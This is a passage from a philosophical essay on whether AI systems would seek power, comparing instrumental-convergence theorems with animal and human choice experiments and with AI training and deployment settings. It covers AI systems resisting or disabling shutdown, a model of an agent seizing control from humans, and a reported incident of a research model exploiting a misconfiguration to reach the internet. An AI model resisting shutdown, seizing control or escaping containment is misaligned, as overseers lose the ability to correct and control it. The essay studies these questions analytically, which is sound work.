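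### Four kinds of power-seeking

"Power-seeking" covers at least four behaviours: keeping options open, avoiding shutdown (or death), gathering resources and controlling others. A common cause of one needn't be a common cause of the rest, and people often do one without another. A student who takes a general degree keeps her options open without controlling anyone. A farmer who puts all his savings into land gathers a resource but has fewer options, because he can't easily turn the land to other uses. A hunger striker risks death to force a government to act.

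The formal results support the four behaviours to very different degrees.

| Behaviour | Formal support | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping options open | Turner and colleagues prove a tendency at certain forks, and Gallow finds one when an agent can take a prize or wait | The agent cares about outcomes, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller |
| Avoiding shutdown | It is a special case of the same theorem | Shutdown offers few distinct outcomes, and survival offers lasting alternatives |
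| Gathering resources | Turner and colleagues offer a conjecture, and Tarsney has a result for resources that help with any goal | The resources are useful for what the agent wants and worth the cost |
| Controlling others | None of these results establishes a general tendency | Other agents would otherwise get in the way, and control is worth the cost |

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting" between these behaviours. Someone who fears that AI will disempower humanity must first show that AI systems are likely to pursue goals that would disempower humanity if achieved. A sceptic may then object that people could turn such a system off. The claim that the system would resist shutdown is a reply to this objection, and it is relevant only once there is some reason to think that the system would pursue a dangerous goal. A proof about shutdown therefore supports the later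 step in the argument but not the earlier one.

Turner and colleagues conjectured that when an agent gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two ways to defend this conjecture.

One argument is that an agent that wants to keep its options open needs resources, both to gain more options and to stop humans from using those resources against it. Thorstad replies with Gallow's point that a future without humans might offer fewer choices. Even if it didn't, an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake.

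The other defence is that the theorems are already about power, so an agent that follows them is seeking it. But "power" there means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek power in this sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

The charge seems fair against an argument that AI would disempower humans. It is weaker against an argument from organisms to AI, which could stop at the claim about shutdown. Avoiding shutdown can also involve control. If a person holds the switch, a robot may be able to guarantee its survival only by taking away that person's ability to use it, which is control over someone else, although only over one decision. The robot might also stay on by being so useful that nobody wants to turn it off, which takes nothing away from anyone.

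### Power that everyone can have at once

Tarsney uses an example about pizza to show that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. A group of friends ordering together all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend can therefore bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, at the same time.

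This is possible because Tarsney measures what one agent could bring about given how the others would actually respond. If one friend became stubborn and insisted on anchovies, the rest would lose their power over the order, even though nobody had taken control of the kitchen or the money. If two friends insisted on different pizzas, neither could be sure of getting their choice. Tarsney suggests that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power will then also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for this to future work.

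A tendency to keep options open can become a tendency to control others, but only in certain circumstances. A family that saves money for emergencies doesn't make its neighbours poorer. But in a drought with only one well, a family that secures its own water may have to keep its neighbours away from the well. The two families could have the same goals and foresight, and differ only in what other people need and will put up with.

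This makes "power-seeking" partly like jade, Kim's example of a single name that covers two different minerals. People often leave a spare key with a neighbour, which is evidence that they like to keep their options open, but hardly evidence that they want to give anyone orders. A finding about one of the four behaviours carries over to another only if the same cause produces both. Option structure can link keeping options open with avoiding shutdown, because death or shutdown usually removes so many options. It can also link them with gathering resources, if the resources serve many purposes and aren't too hard to get. The link with controlling others is much weaker, since it depends on conflict. It would therefore be a mistake to add up examples of all four behaviours in people and treat the total as evidence that AI systems will want to control others.

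### The extrapolator's circle

Even if people and AI systems keep their options open for the same reason, studying people may not help us understand AI. We can't tell whether the human evidence applies to an AI system unless we know that the system selects means to goals and faces the right sort of options. But if we know that, we may be able to predict its behaviour from the theory alone, without the human evidence.

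The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Critics of animal experiments have raised it about medicine. Scientists test a chemical on rats because they can't ethically test it on people. But to show that rats are a good model, they seem to need detailed knowledge of how the chemical affects people, and with that knowledge they wouldn't need the rats.

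One could avoid the circle by assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that extrapolation would then be easiest to justify when we know least, because we would know of the fewest differences.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. We work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the model, and compare the model with the target only at the steps where they are likely to differ in a way that matters. Comparing them is especially useful at a late step that every influence of the cause has to pass through. Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that this can be enough because, if the cause still makes a difference at that step, any earlier differences between model and target haven't blocked it.

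Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which also causes it. So scientists needed to know whether people were more like rats or more like mice. All three species broke down the poisons similarly in the first stage, but only mice made them harmless very effectively in the second. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same type of mutation as the cells of living rats. The scientists could conclude that the rat was the better model without giving anyone cancer or tracing every step in the human body. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether they escaped the circle.

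For an AI system that plans, researchers might examine the step at which it compares where its available actions would lead. They could give it small, harmless choices like the one between the two rooms, and lock or unlock the boxes. If its choices change accordingly, this would show that it responds to later options, even if researchers don't understand how the rest of the network works. They still wouldn't know how it would weigh such options against serious harm to someone.

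Khosrowi argues that Steel's method works less well for predicting something that has never happened. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed to the poison and some had cancer, and scientists were looking for the cause. Suppose a charity wants to hand out mosquito nets in a region that has never had any. The nets reduced malaria elsewhere, but some people use them for fishing. The charity can't learn from a survey of existing behaviour in the region whether people there will hang the nets over their beds, because they have no nets. It could find out by handing some out, but then it would be studying the region directly and would no longer need to extrapolate.

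Whether an AI system would seize great power if it could is a question more like the case of the nets. A system that has never had the chance has left no record of what it would do, and giving it the chance as a test would be reckless. Khosrowi suggests two partial remedies for the nets. The charity could test them on local mosquitoes and ask people how they would use them. Researchers can likewise test parts of an AI system's decision-making in safe settings and ask the system what it would do. But Khosrowi warns that people may misjudge their future behaviour or have reasons to misreport it, and a power-seeking system would have an obvious reason to deny that it would seize power.

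### What human cases can add

In practice, we may often know that an AI system makes plans and has several options, but not whether imperfect agents do what the theory recommends. The comparison with people and animals in premise (4) is meant to fill this gap.

A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much we could learn about an AI system from human behaviour. Let H be the hypothesis that agents with limited foresight generally prefer actions that keep useful options open, and suppose H starts with a probability of 50%. Suppose also that a particular AI system has an 80% chance of behaving this way if H is true and a 40% chance if it is false, or 60% overall. We then study people and find that they behave this way. The chance of this finding was 90% if H is true and 60% if it is false, because people might have the habit for reasons peculiar to human brains. The finding raises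 the probability of H from 50% to 60%, and the probability that the AI system behaves this way from 60% to 64%.

If people had not behaved this way, the probability of H would have dropped to 20% and the prediction to 48%. In this example, that failure would have changed the prediction three times as much as the success did, because we already partly expected the success. A second success, in a species that developed the behaviour independently and with the same probabilities as before, would raise the prediction to about 68%. If researchers had already seen the AI system behave this way in the situation we care about, the evidence from people would add nothing to the prediction.

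Human and animal cases can also show researchers what to look for in AI systems. Scientists found the important stage in the breakdown of aflatoxins partly because mice and rats gave different results. Similarly, if two groups of people have similar options and only one group keeps them open, the difference between the groups may be worth checking for in an AI system. That difference might be how far ahead they plan or whether they expect others to retaliate.

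## Why humans and other organisms seek power

Premise (4) is that option structure explains the power-seeking we observe in humans and other organisms. On this view, they seek power because it helps them get whatever else they want. The rival explanation is that evolution gave some of them a drive for status or control for its own sake. An AI system that never evolved would have no such drive, so human ambition would be little evidence about whether it would seek power.

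### The evolved-drive objection

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people link intelligence with dominance because of our history as primates, in which intelligence helped individuals rise in rank and reproduce. They see intelligence as only an ability to pursue goals, which does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

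LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. Their best evidence comes from Asian elephants. Females live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Differences in intelligence seem unlikely to explain this contrast.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, similarly argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In his view, human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources only because it is a product of natural selection, which is competitive. Some commenters on the online post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker didn't seem to know about instrumental convergence. The complaint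 is only partly fair, because his essay does discuss a machine that harms people as a side effect of pursuing an ordinary goal. He replies that people clever enough to build such a machine would test it before giving it control of anything important, and that an intelligent machine would know how to balance conflicting goals. He is answering predictions of catastrophe, and doesn't address whether a machine with an ordinary goal would have a reason to gather resources.

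Hunger is a useful comparison for power-seeking. People eat because they are hungry, and rarely because they have worked out that they need energy. A cleaning robot doesn't get hungry, but like Omohundro's chess robot, it can have a reason to keep itself running, and so to charge its battery.

The objection weakens the human evidence more. If people eat because they are hungry, watching them eat tells us very little about whether a planner without hunger will think to charge its battery. Similarly, if people seek promotion because they enjoy rank, their careers don't show that agents in general pursue power when it is useful. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* objects that instrumental convergence treats AI too much like an evolved organism. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot doesn't depend on any comparison with organisms, so this criticism doesn't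 affect it, but it is a reasonable worry about premise (4), which relies on such a comparison.

### A drive that evolved because power was useful

The two explanations can both be true. Selection may have produced a drive for rank because rank helped our ancestors have offspring. Testosterone would then be part of the mechanism that makes male elephants fight, and mating opportunities would explain why they have it.

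It is less clear that this would count as instrumental convergence, since the standard for selection is the same in every species. Farm animals give some idea of what happens when the standard changes. On a wool farm, the number of lambs a ram fathers depends largely on whether the farmer likes his fleece. He must still eat and stay alive to grow one, so food and survival are as useful to him as they were to his wild ancestors. Defeating other rams is much less useful, because the farmer decides which rams breed. Rams still fight because they inherited the habit.

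An evolved drive for power can support convergence only if power helped the animal reproduce in a way that would also help with other goals. Energy and escape routes, for example, are useful for almost anything an animal might do. Male elephants' fights help them win mates, but that gives us no reason to expect dominance-seeking in an agent that has no use for mates. Rank that brings an animal more food is an intermediate case.

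### Animals that prefer to have a choice

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by making extra options useless and seeing whether animals or people still want them. *Freedom and knowledge* (Catania, 1975) describes an experiment in which pigeons pecked at white keys to reach the next stage. One route led to two lit keys, either of which could produce food, and the other led to only one. The pigeons preferred the route with two keys.

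The pigeons may simply have liked seeing two lights. Catania and Sagvolden (1980) therefore used four lit keys on both routes in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*. Green keys produced food for the first peck after a fixed time, and red keys produced none. The free-choice route led to three green keys and one red, while the forced-choice route led to one green and three red. The pigeons consistently preferred the free-choice route, although one green key would have fed them just as well as three. However, that route also showed them more keys of the colour that went with food.

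*Choosing to Choose* (Goldsmith, 2013) replicated the 1975 result with hens. But the preference for having a choice isn't very strong. In one experiment (abstract on the website Behaviorist Book Club), pigeons preferred standard keys to small ones, and this usually outweighed their preference for a choice. According to the same site's summary of a 1981 experiment, pigeons almost always avoided a choice between two amounts of food when they could take a route with no choice and the same total payoff.

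Catania and Sagvolden offered two explanations for their result. A pigeon may learn during its life that whatever it wants at the moment is more often available when it has several alternatives. Or evolution may have favoured birds that like having a choice. In both cases, the preference exists because extra options were useful to the pigeon or its ancestors outside the laboratory, and it persists in a box where they are useless.

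An experiment with capuchin monkeys comes closer to the situations that the theorems describe, because the monkeys could lose an option for good. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) reviews this study by Perdue and Brown, in which capuchins chose between two icons that carried different risks but gave the same average reward. Whenever a monkey chose one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually disappeared unless the monkey chose it again. The monkeys periodically picked the icon they liked less, which kept it from disappearing. They may have been protecting the option, or the shrinking may have caught their attention. A version in which an icon shrank but never disappeared could help distinguish these explanations.

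Englund and Cronin also report that other monkeys prefer two options to one when the rewards are equal, and so do rats. These species may all have inherited the preference from a common ancestor, so finding it in an octopus would be stronger evidence that it evolved more than once. Most of the research is on primates, and Englund and Cronin call for more work on reptiles, fish and invertebrates.

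### People who pay to choose

People like having a choice too. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) showed people cues that signalled whether they would get to choose. People preferred the cues for a choice, even though the money at stake was the same, and those cues produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in motivation. In a follow-up, *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses*, people preferred the cues for a choice when they could win money, but on average had no such preference when they could only lose it. If people valued choice simply because it usually leads to better results, one might expect them to want it just as much for avoiding losses.

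Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, measured how much people would give up to have a choice. On each trial, 58 people could either choose between two images or accept a single image picked by a computer. Each image had a fixed probability of giving a reward, and the better image in the pair was as likely to give one as the computer's. People took the choice on 64% of trials. In one version, the computer's image and one image in the pair always gave a reward, and the other image never did. Having the choice could only lead to mistakes, and people who took it lost about 1% of their rewards, but they still took it 66% of the time.

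Munuera and colleagues then tested whether another 36 people would give up reward to choose between two images themselves instead of taking the computer's image. The better image in the pair always paid 75% of the time. When the computer's image also paid 75% of the time, people chose for themselves on 68% of trials. This fell to 49% when the computer's image paid 85% of the time, and to 39% when it paid 95%. The researchers estimated that an average person would be indifferent if the computer's image paid 88% of the time, about 17% more reward than the better image in the pair.

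People's preference for choosing did not fade once they knew the reward for every image, as it should have if they wanted a choice only to explore or keep their options open. *Choosing to choose or not* (Shoval, Karsh and Eitam, 2022) also found that choosing is itself rewarding. In the first experiment, 107 students opened one box from each of 100 pairs. They chose the box themselves for 50 pairs and followed a computer's directions for the other 50, and got the same sequence of points both times. When asked how they would like to continue, 81% wanted to choose for themselves. The students had enjoyed choosing more, rating it 6.5 out of 9 compared with 5.0 for following directions, but they did not think it had earned them more points. In later experiments, an unrelated mental task made the preference much weaker. Shoval and colleagues infer that a lifetime of learning that choosing brings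 rewards can't be the whole explanation.

So these people were probably not protecting their options as a means to something else. This counts against premise (4) if the premise is about planning. The result is still compatible with the view that selection or early learning gave people a taste for choice because options are generally useful. On that view, however, we could expect the same taste in an AI system only if something in its history had the same effect. A system without the taste would have to work out when an option was worth keeping.

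### Influence and autonomy

A promotion usually gives someone both influence over other people and more autonomy, or freedom from other people's influence. Nine studies in Europe, the United States and India examined which of these makes people want power. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more power, while experiencing it as influence did not predict this desire. Gaining autonomy, unlike gaining influence, also satisfied the desire for power. *Power and Choice* makes the related proposal that power and choice both serve a need for personal control, so people who lack one will want the other more.

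These results support the idea that people seek high positions largely as a means to other ends. For example, someone who wants to run a department so that nobody else can change her schedule may lose interest in the job if she becomes self-employed. People may still value autonomy for its own sake, but it serves far more purposes than giving orders does.

Influence may also be a poor way to get autonomy. A manager, for example, can direct a team and still have to answer every message from superiors. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined new data from 298 people with existing data from 498 and found that people with more influence did not tend to have more autonomy.

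Researchers disagree about how well some related findings replicate. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”*, repeated a 2009 experiment with 295 people instead of 113. The original study had found that influence and autonomy have opposite effects on stereotyping but both make people readier to pursue rewards. Mayiwar and Lai found a weaker version of the first effect and did not reproduce the second. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new data largely supported their findings. The dispute is about how power affects people who have it, so it doesn't directly address why people seek it.

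In an experiment reported in *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), 193 students could buy power that would bring them neither money nor autonomy. Each student and a partner started with $12.30. The student could spend up to $2 for the ability to change the partner's earnings, and the partner could do nothing in return. Even so, 76% of the students bought this power in at least two of the 11 rounds. Overall, 28% only ever raised their partners' earnings, 10% only ever lowered them, and 37% did both.

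Participants seem to have bought power for reasons other than its results. Gidseg later let them choose between the outcome they had bought and one in which both people kept $12.30. Those who had bought power in at least two rounds chose the second outcome in 74% to 99% of cases, depending on the group. Many paid just as much for control over a partner's points when the points were worthless. Students also didn't use about a quarter of the power they bought.

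This is good evidence that many people value some power over others for its own sake, as Pinker would expect, but weaker evidence of a drive for status. The students bought no more power when they were certain to be the one in charge, or when their partners would learn exactly what they had done. That fits poorly with a wish for prestige, which Suessenbach's *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* treats as a separate motive from dominance and leadership. Gidseg concludes that the students liked having a range of outcomes to choose from, so their choices may reflect the same taste that makes people want to open their own boxes. The sums were also small, and some students may have bought power because it gave them something to do.

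### Organisms that give up power

Some organisms, such as the salmon that die after breeding once, appear to do the opposite of what convergence predicts. Suppose a female salmon can either lay 3,000 eggs and die, or lay 2,000 and save enough energy for a chance of breeding again. If that chance is one in ten each time, saving energy gives her an average of about 2,220 eggs over her lifetime (2,000 + 200 + 20 + …), so she does better to lay all 3,000 at once. If the chance is one in two, saving energy gives her an average of 4,000 eggs and is the better choice.

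The salmon is therefore consistent with convergence, because the future it gives up was probably out of reach anyway. One could explain away any counterexample like this, but the explanation does predict that organisms should keep more in reserve where they are more likely to survive and breed again. Two related giant lobelias on Mount Kenya fit this prediction. One grows on dry, rocky slopes, where a plant would have little chance of flowering again, and it flowers once and dies. The other grows in wetter ground and flowers repeatedly.

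A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in its skin. She is a counterexample to the claim that every organism protects itself. But workers seldom have offspring, and pass on their genes mainly through the queen, who is usually their mother. If a worker's death helps to save the colony, the genes behind her behaviour can spread. Selection has therefore given her a different goal, or something that functions as one, which is to protect the colony rather than herself. The colony looks much more like Bostrom's agent, since it stores honey, guards its entrance and raises a new queen if it loses the old one. Anyone who wants to count organisms as evidence must first decide whether to treat the hive or each bee as the agent.

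Human groups that restrain ambitious members are a harder case, because the people in them can plan and could presumably benefit from power. Many nomadic foragers live without chiefs or marked differences in rank. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1993 that they stay equal despite wishing to dominate. A passage of his reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* traces their equality to a "dislike of being dominated", which small communities turn into something like a policy. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to rise above them. A review of his book in American Scientist stresses how vigilant and aggressive the ordinary members have to be.

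A teaching page at SIUE, an American university, sums up Boehm's view of human nature as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." If that is right, the would-be chief gives up because the others have made sure he would lose too much by trying. He may have the same goals as a king but different options. People's options also differ in settled farming societies, where hierarchy is common. The case therefore contradicts the claim that people always seek control over others, but not the claim that they seek it when it is useful and they wouldn't lose too much by trying.

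It doesn't rule out an evolved drive either, since a dislike of being dominated could be as much a product of primate history as the wish to dominate. But the foragers do illustrate how a wish to keep one's own options can lead to control over someone else, because a group that wants to be free of a bully has to restrain him.

### What the organisms are evidence for

Keeping options open has the best direct support of the four kinds of power-seeking. Pigeons, monkeys and people all tend to prefer having a choice, and some of them give up a reward to have one. But the preference is modest. A larger response key or a 20% better reward can outweigh it, and much of it seems to be a liking for choice itself.

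Avoiding death is widespread among organisms, but it is weak evidence about AI. Animals that were careless with their lives before breeding left few descendants, so selection would have produced a fear of death even if survival did not help individuals get anything else they wanted. Cases in which a person's caution changes with their other goals are more informative. A climber who gives up dangerous routes because her new child will need her is protecting her life as a means of caring for the child. A planner with no fear of death could reason in the same way.

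People's pursuit of money supports an instrumental explanation for gathering resources, despite the evolved-drive objection, because money is too recent for evolution to have given us a specific drive for it. Children have to learn what money is for, and adults with very different goals want some because it buys so many things. Some of the pursuit of wealth is surely competition for status, as Bostrom observed, and a machine without a similar motive would not have that reason to seek it. But people who care little about status also keep savings, which is evidence that agents with limited foresight will gather a moderate amount of a resource that serves many purposes.

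The evidence on controlling others is the hardest to use. Male elephants fight for mates, Gidseg's students paid for a power that brought them nothing else, and foragers restrain bullies to protect their own freedom. Only the foragers control others as a means to an end that many other agents might share, and they do it because the bullies threaten them. Their case supports a prediction that an AI system may try to control people who stand in the way of its goals, if it can do so easily, but not that it will try to control people who leave it alone.

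## Whether AI training and deployment offer the same options

Premise (5) requires an AI system to select means to goals, and to face choices with an option structure like that of the choices people and animals face. Whether a system meets the second requirement depends on its surroundings. A sparrow that fails to escape a hawk gets no second try, while a program that loses a video game starts another a moment later. The same network could therefore have options to protect in one setting and none in another.

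### What the surroundings must provide

The formal results, and the arguments that apply them to AI, rely on five conditions.

1. *Some choices close off outcomes for good.* Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. If it breaks the vase, it loses every outcome with an intact vase. Moving a chair is different, because the robot can move it back.
2. *Shutdown has no exit.* If someone will soon turn the agent back on, shutdown is only a pause.
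3. *The agent has a long horizon.* It gives substantial weight to what happens many steps later.
4. *The agent knows its options.* An agent that doesn't know about its off switch has no reason to guard it.
5. *The agent's goal reaches beyond the current task.* However patient an agent is, it gains nothing by running tomorrow if all it wants is to finish today's crossword.

The horizon matters because the strongest results about shutdown describe very patient agents. In the eight-state building, an agent with a γ of 0 chooses only by the reward of its next state, which can be the left hall, the right hall or shutdown. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown is the best choice a third of the time. Adding a thousand rooms behind the right hall wouldn't change that, but it would make a patient agent much less likely to shut down.

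A longer horizon doesn't always push a choice in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. With a discount factor of γ, that branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². If the left branch is worth 8, an agent prefers the right branch when γ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Below that range the agent gives the 50 little weight, and above it the later loss cancels most of the gain.

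*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies discounting to an agent that humans may shut down. The agent earns the same reward on every step, with a fixed chance each time of being shut down for good. It can remove this risk by seizing control, but it then gives up one step's reward and whatever it loses in the conflict. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per step. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, seizing control is worth 99 steps' reward before conflict losses and staying under human authority is worth about 50, so the agent gains by seizing control unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' reward in the conflict. If γ is 0.9, seizing control is worth 9 steps' reward and staying about 9.2, so seizing control isn't worthwhile even without conflict losses.

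Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the patient agent would need a better than 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other drawbacks. A sixth condition to check is therefore whether rivals could stop the agent or retaliate. The theorems don't require rivals, but we can't predict what an agent will do without checking this condition.

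Saklakov leaves cases with several AI systems, or several groups of humans, for later work. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly discussed power-seeking for one agent at a time. It suggests that agents competing for limited resources might come to rely on dominance, fear and prestige. That suggestion is based on how human groups behave, so using it as independent evidence that AI systems resemble people would be circular.

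### Four settings

The table compares a human life with three settings for an AI system.

| Condition | Human life | Game with resets | Post-training of a language model | Deployed agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that close off outcomes for good | Many | Only until the reset | Usually only until the task ends | Many, if it can act on real accounts and files |
| Shutdown with no exit | Death | No, the game restarts | Rarely part of the task | Depends on whether anyone restarts it in time |
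| Long horizon | Up to decades | One episode | One task, short or long | From minutes to days, or longer for standing instructions |
| Knowledge of the options | Partial | Whatever the agent learns by playing | Wide general knowledge, less about its own situation | Wide, but with gaps |
| Goals beyond the current task | Usually | Not rewarded | Not directly rewarded, but possible | Depends on the instructions and on what training produced |
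| Rivals who can push back | Other people | Only opponents in the game | Developers control the setting | Users, operators, security staff and other agents |

A human life meets all the conditions, though not every choice does. People who move to another city can often move back, but they may never be able to buy back a family farm they have sold. Most people also have goals that extend beyond what they are doing now, such as a secure old age or a good life for their children.

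People cannot learn from their own deaths, so they learn about death from what happens to others, and natural selection has also made them fear it. An AI system needs some comparable source of knowledge or aversion to treat shutdown as a loss.

### Why a game may give no lesson about shutdown

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of decision problem. The first lasts a fixed number of steps, and the second ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. The other two go on forever, and the agent maximises discounted reward in the third and long-run average reward in the fourth. Turner and colleagues' result about avoiding shutdown concerns the fourth kind, but games used for training usually belong to the first two. According to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an episode commonly ends and resets when the agent succeeds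 or fails beyond recovery.

In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the final screen stays up forever, so a player who dies can't reach any other outcome. In training, however, the software restarts the game, so dying would only delay an agent that cared about its score over thousands of games.

Most training methods add up the rewards within an episode and make the actions that led to higher totals more likely. Rewards from the next episode don't count, so these methods don't encourage an agent to seek reward across thousands of games. What the agent learns about the end of an episode therefore depends on how the designers set up that ending.

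If every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the agent does, the agent earns nothing by trying to delay the end. But if failure ends the episode early, the agent misses the points it could still have earned, so it learns to avoid that failure. Turner and colleagues mention that in Atari games, staying alive helps an agent finish the game and also helps one rewarded for curiosity.

An agent can even learn to hurry to end an episode. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and its discount factor γ is 0.99. A careful policy succeeds 80% of the time but takes 100 steps, while a hasty one succeeds 50% of the time and takes 10. If success ends the episode, the careful policy has an expected discounted reward of 0.29 and the hasty one 0.45. If the episode always has the same length and the agent gets the reward on the last step, the careful policy is better however much the agent discounts.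 *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* proves a general version of this result.

The agent learns that ghosts lower its score, but none of this training teaches it about being switched off. If an engineer stops the program halfway through a game and discards the unfinished episode, the training process makes no adjustment to the agent.

Developers keep AI systems that are useful to them and retire others, which is a kind of selection. A system that made itself hard to switch off would probably be among the first they retired. This differs from the selection that gave animals a fear of predators, because predators don't spare animals that let themselves be caught.

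What we know about animals may help us predict how an agent plays within a game, since an agent that keeps several escape routes from the ghosts faces much the same problem as the sparrow by the hedge. But that evidence gives us little reason to think the agent will care whether anyone starts another game.

### Post-training in a closed environment

A language model first learns to predict text. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions and do useful work, often by rewarding good results. In the simplest case, the model answers one question, gets a score and goes on to an unrelated question. An early sentence may limit what the model can sensibly write later in the same answer, but no answer gives it more control over the next question.

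Longer tasks offer a model more options. A model fixing a program may delete a file in the first minute and need it in the tenth. The deletion is permanent within that task, but the software running the task can restore every file before the next attempt.

Developers also limit a model's options outside the task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains models during research, before its staff use them and before their release to customers. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the company's most advanced models now use a stored version of the web during training instead of the live internet. A model can read a stored page, but it can't use the page to send anyone a message or open an account.

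The options a system has may differ from those its designers intended. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. The model briefly had options that its designers had meant to exclude. To judge whether a training environment satisfies premise (5), we need to know what the system could actually do in it, which a description of the intended task may not include.

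A language model may also have learned about options that no training task has offered. Its training text describes servers, passwords and off switches, so the model could understand what shutdown is without having faced it. In this respect it is more like a person who learns about death from others than a game-playing agent trained only on its game.

Knowledge alone doesn't give a model a reason to protect itself. Post-training rewards depend mainly on the current task, so they don't directly teach the model to care what happens afterwards. But training may still give the model such a concern, even if the designers never specified it. A model that did care about later events would have a reason to care how training changed it, even if its task lasted only a minute.

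### Deployed agents

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that its research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models. A deployed agent may have tools for sending email, running programs and making payments, as well as credentials, such as passwords, that let it act in someone's name. An agent looking after a shop's website could delete the only backup or email every customer the promise of a refund, and no software would undo these actions when the task ended.

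Deployed agents can also do longer jobs than before. Researchers at METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defined a system's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take on tasks that the system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are rapidly improving at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the estimated human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would affect their growth rate much less.

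A time horizon measures how long a job takes a human, not how far ahead the agent plans. A lorry driver can complete a two-day journey by following one road sign after another. But a longer job has more points where an early choice affects a later one, so an agent that ignores later steps is more likely to fail. Completing longer jobs is therefore some evidence that an agent plans further ahead, but it doesn't show whether the agent cares about anything after the job.

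Whether an AI agent has a reason to keep running depends partly on its instructions. If a user asks it to book a train ticket, the goal gives it no reason to keep running once it has the ticket. If the user asks it to keep a website online, the job has no natural end, and the website may fail while the agent is off.

The effect of shutdown on software is also less clear than the effect of death on an animal. An operator may stop an agent in the evening and restart it from saved files in the morning. The pause could be harmless for the agent looking after the website, but an agent that has to submit a bid by midnight would permanently lose its chance to do so. If several copies are working on the same job, stopping one may hardly matter. As with the bee and the hive, we have to decide what counts as the agent before we can say what it would lose.

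A deployed agent and its overseers usually have incomplete knowledge of the agent's options. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI system whose goal is to help a human. The system can disable its off switch and act immediately, wait for the human's decision, or turn itself off. If the system and the human each see only part of the situation, the system may have a reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

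For example, suppose a program is running slowly, which usually means it is stuck. A sensible operator who sees only the speed will stop it. A system that also sees that the program is about to finish will expect stopping it to be a mistake, so it has a reason to prevent the operator from doing so. In the model, a rational system always defers to a human who is better informed and never to one who is less informed. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the system less can have unexpected effects on whether the system defers.

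This gives an agent a reason to control someone even when their final goals don't conflict. People sometimes have this reason too, as when a passenger grabs the steering wheel after seeing a cyclist the driver has missed. Such cases could support inferences from how people behave to how deployed agents will behave, but only where the agent knows something its overseer doesn't.

Deployed agents usually have rivals, in the sense of people who can limit their power. An operator can read an agent's records and cancel its passwords, and security staff at other companies can block it. An agent in this position cannot get near-absolute power. Its choices look more like those of an employee who has some authority and could lose it, so evidence about employees is more relevant than evidence about dictators.

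### From a narrow setting to a wider one

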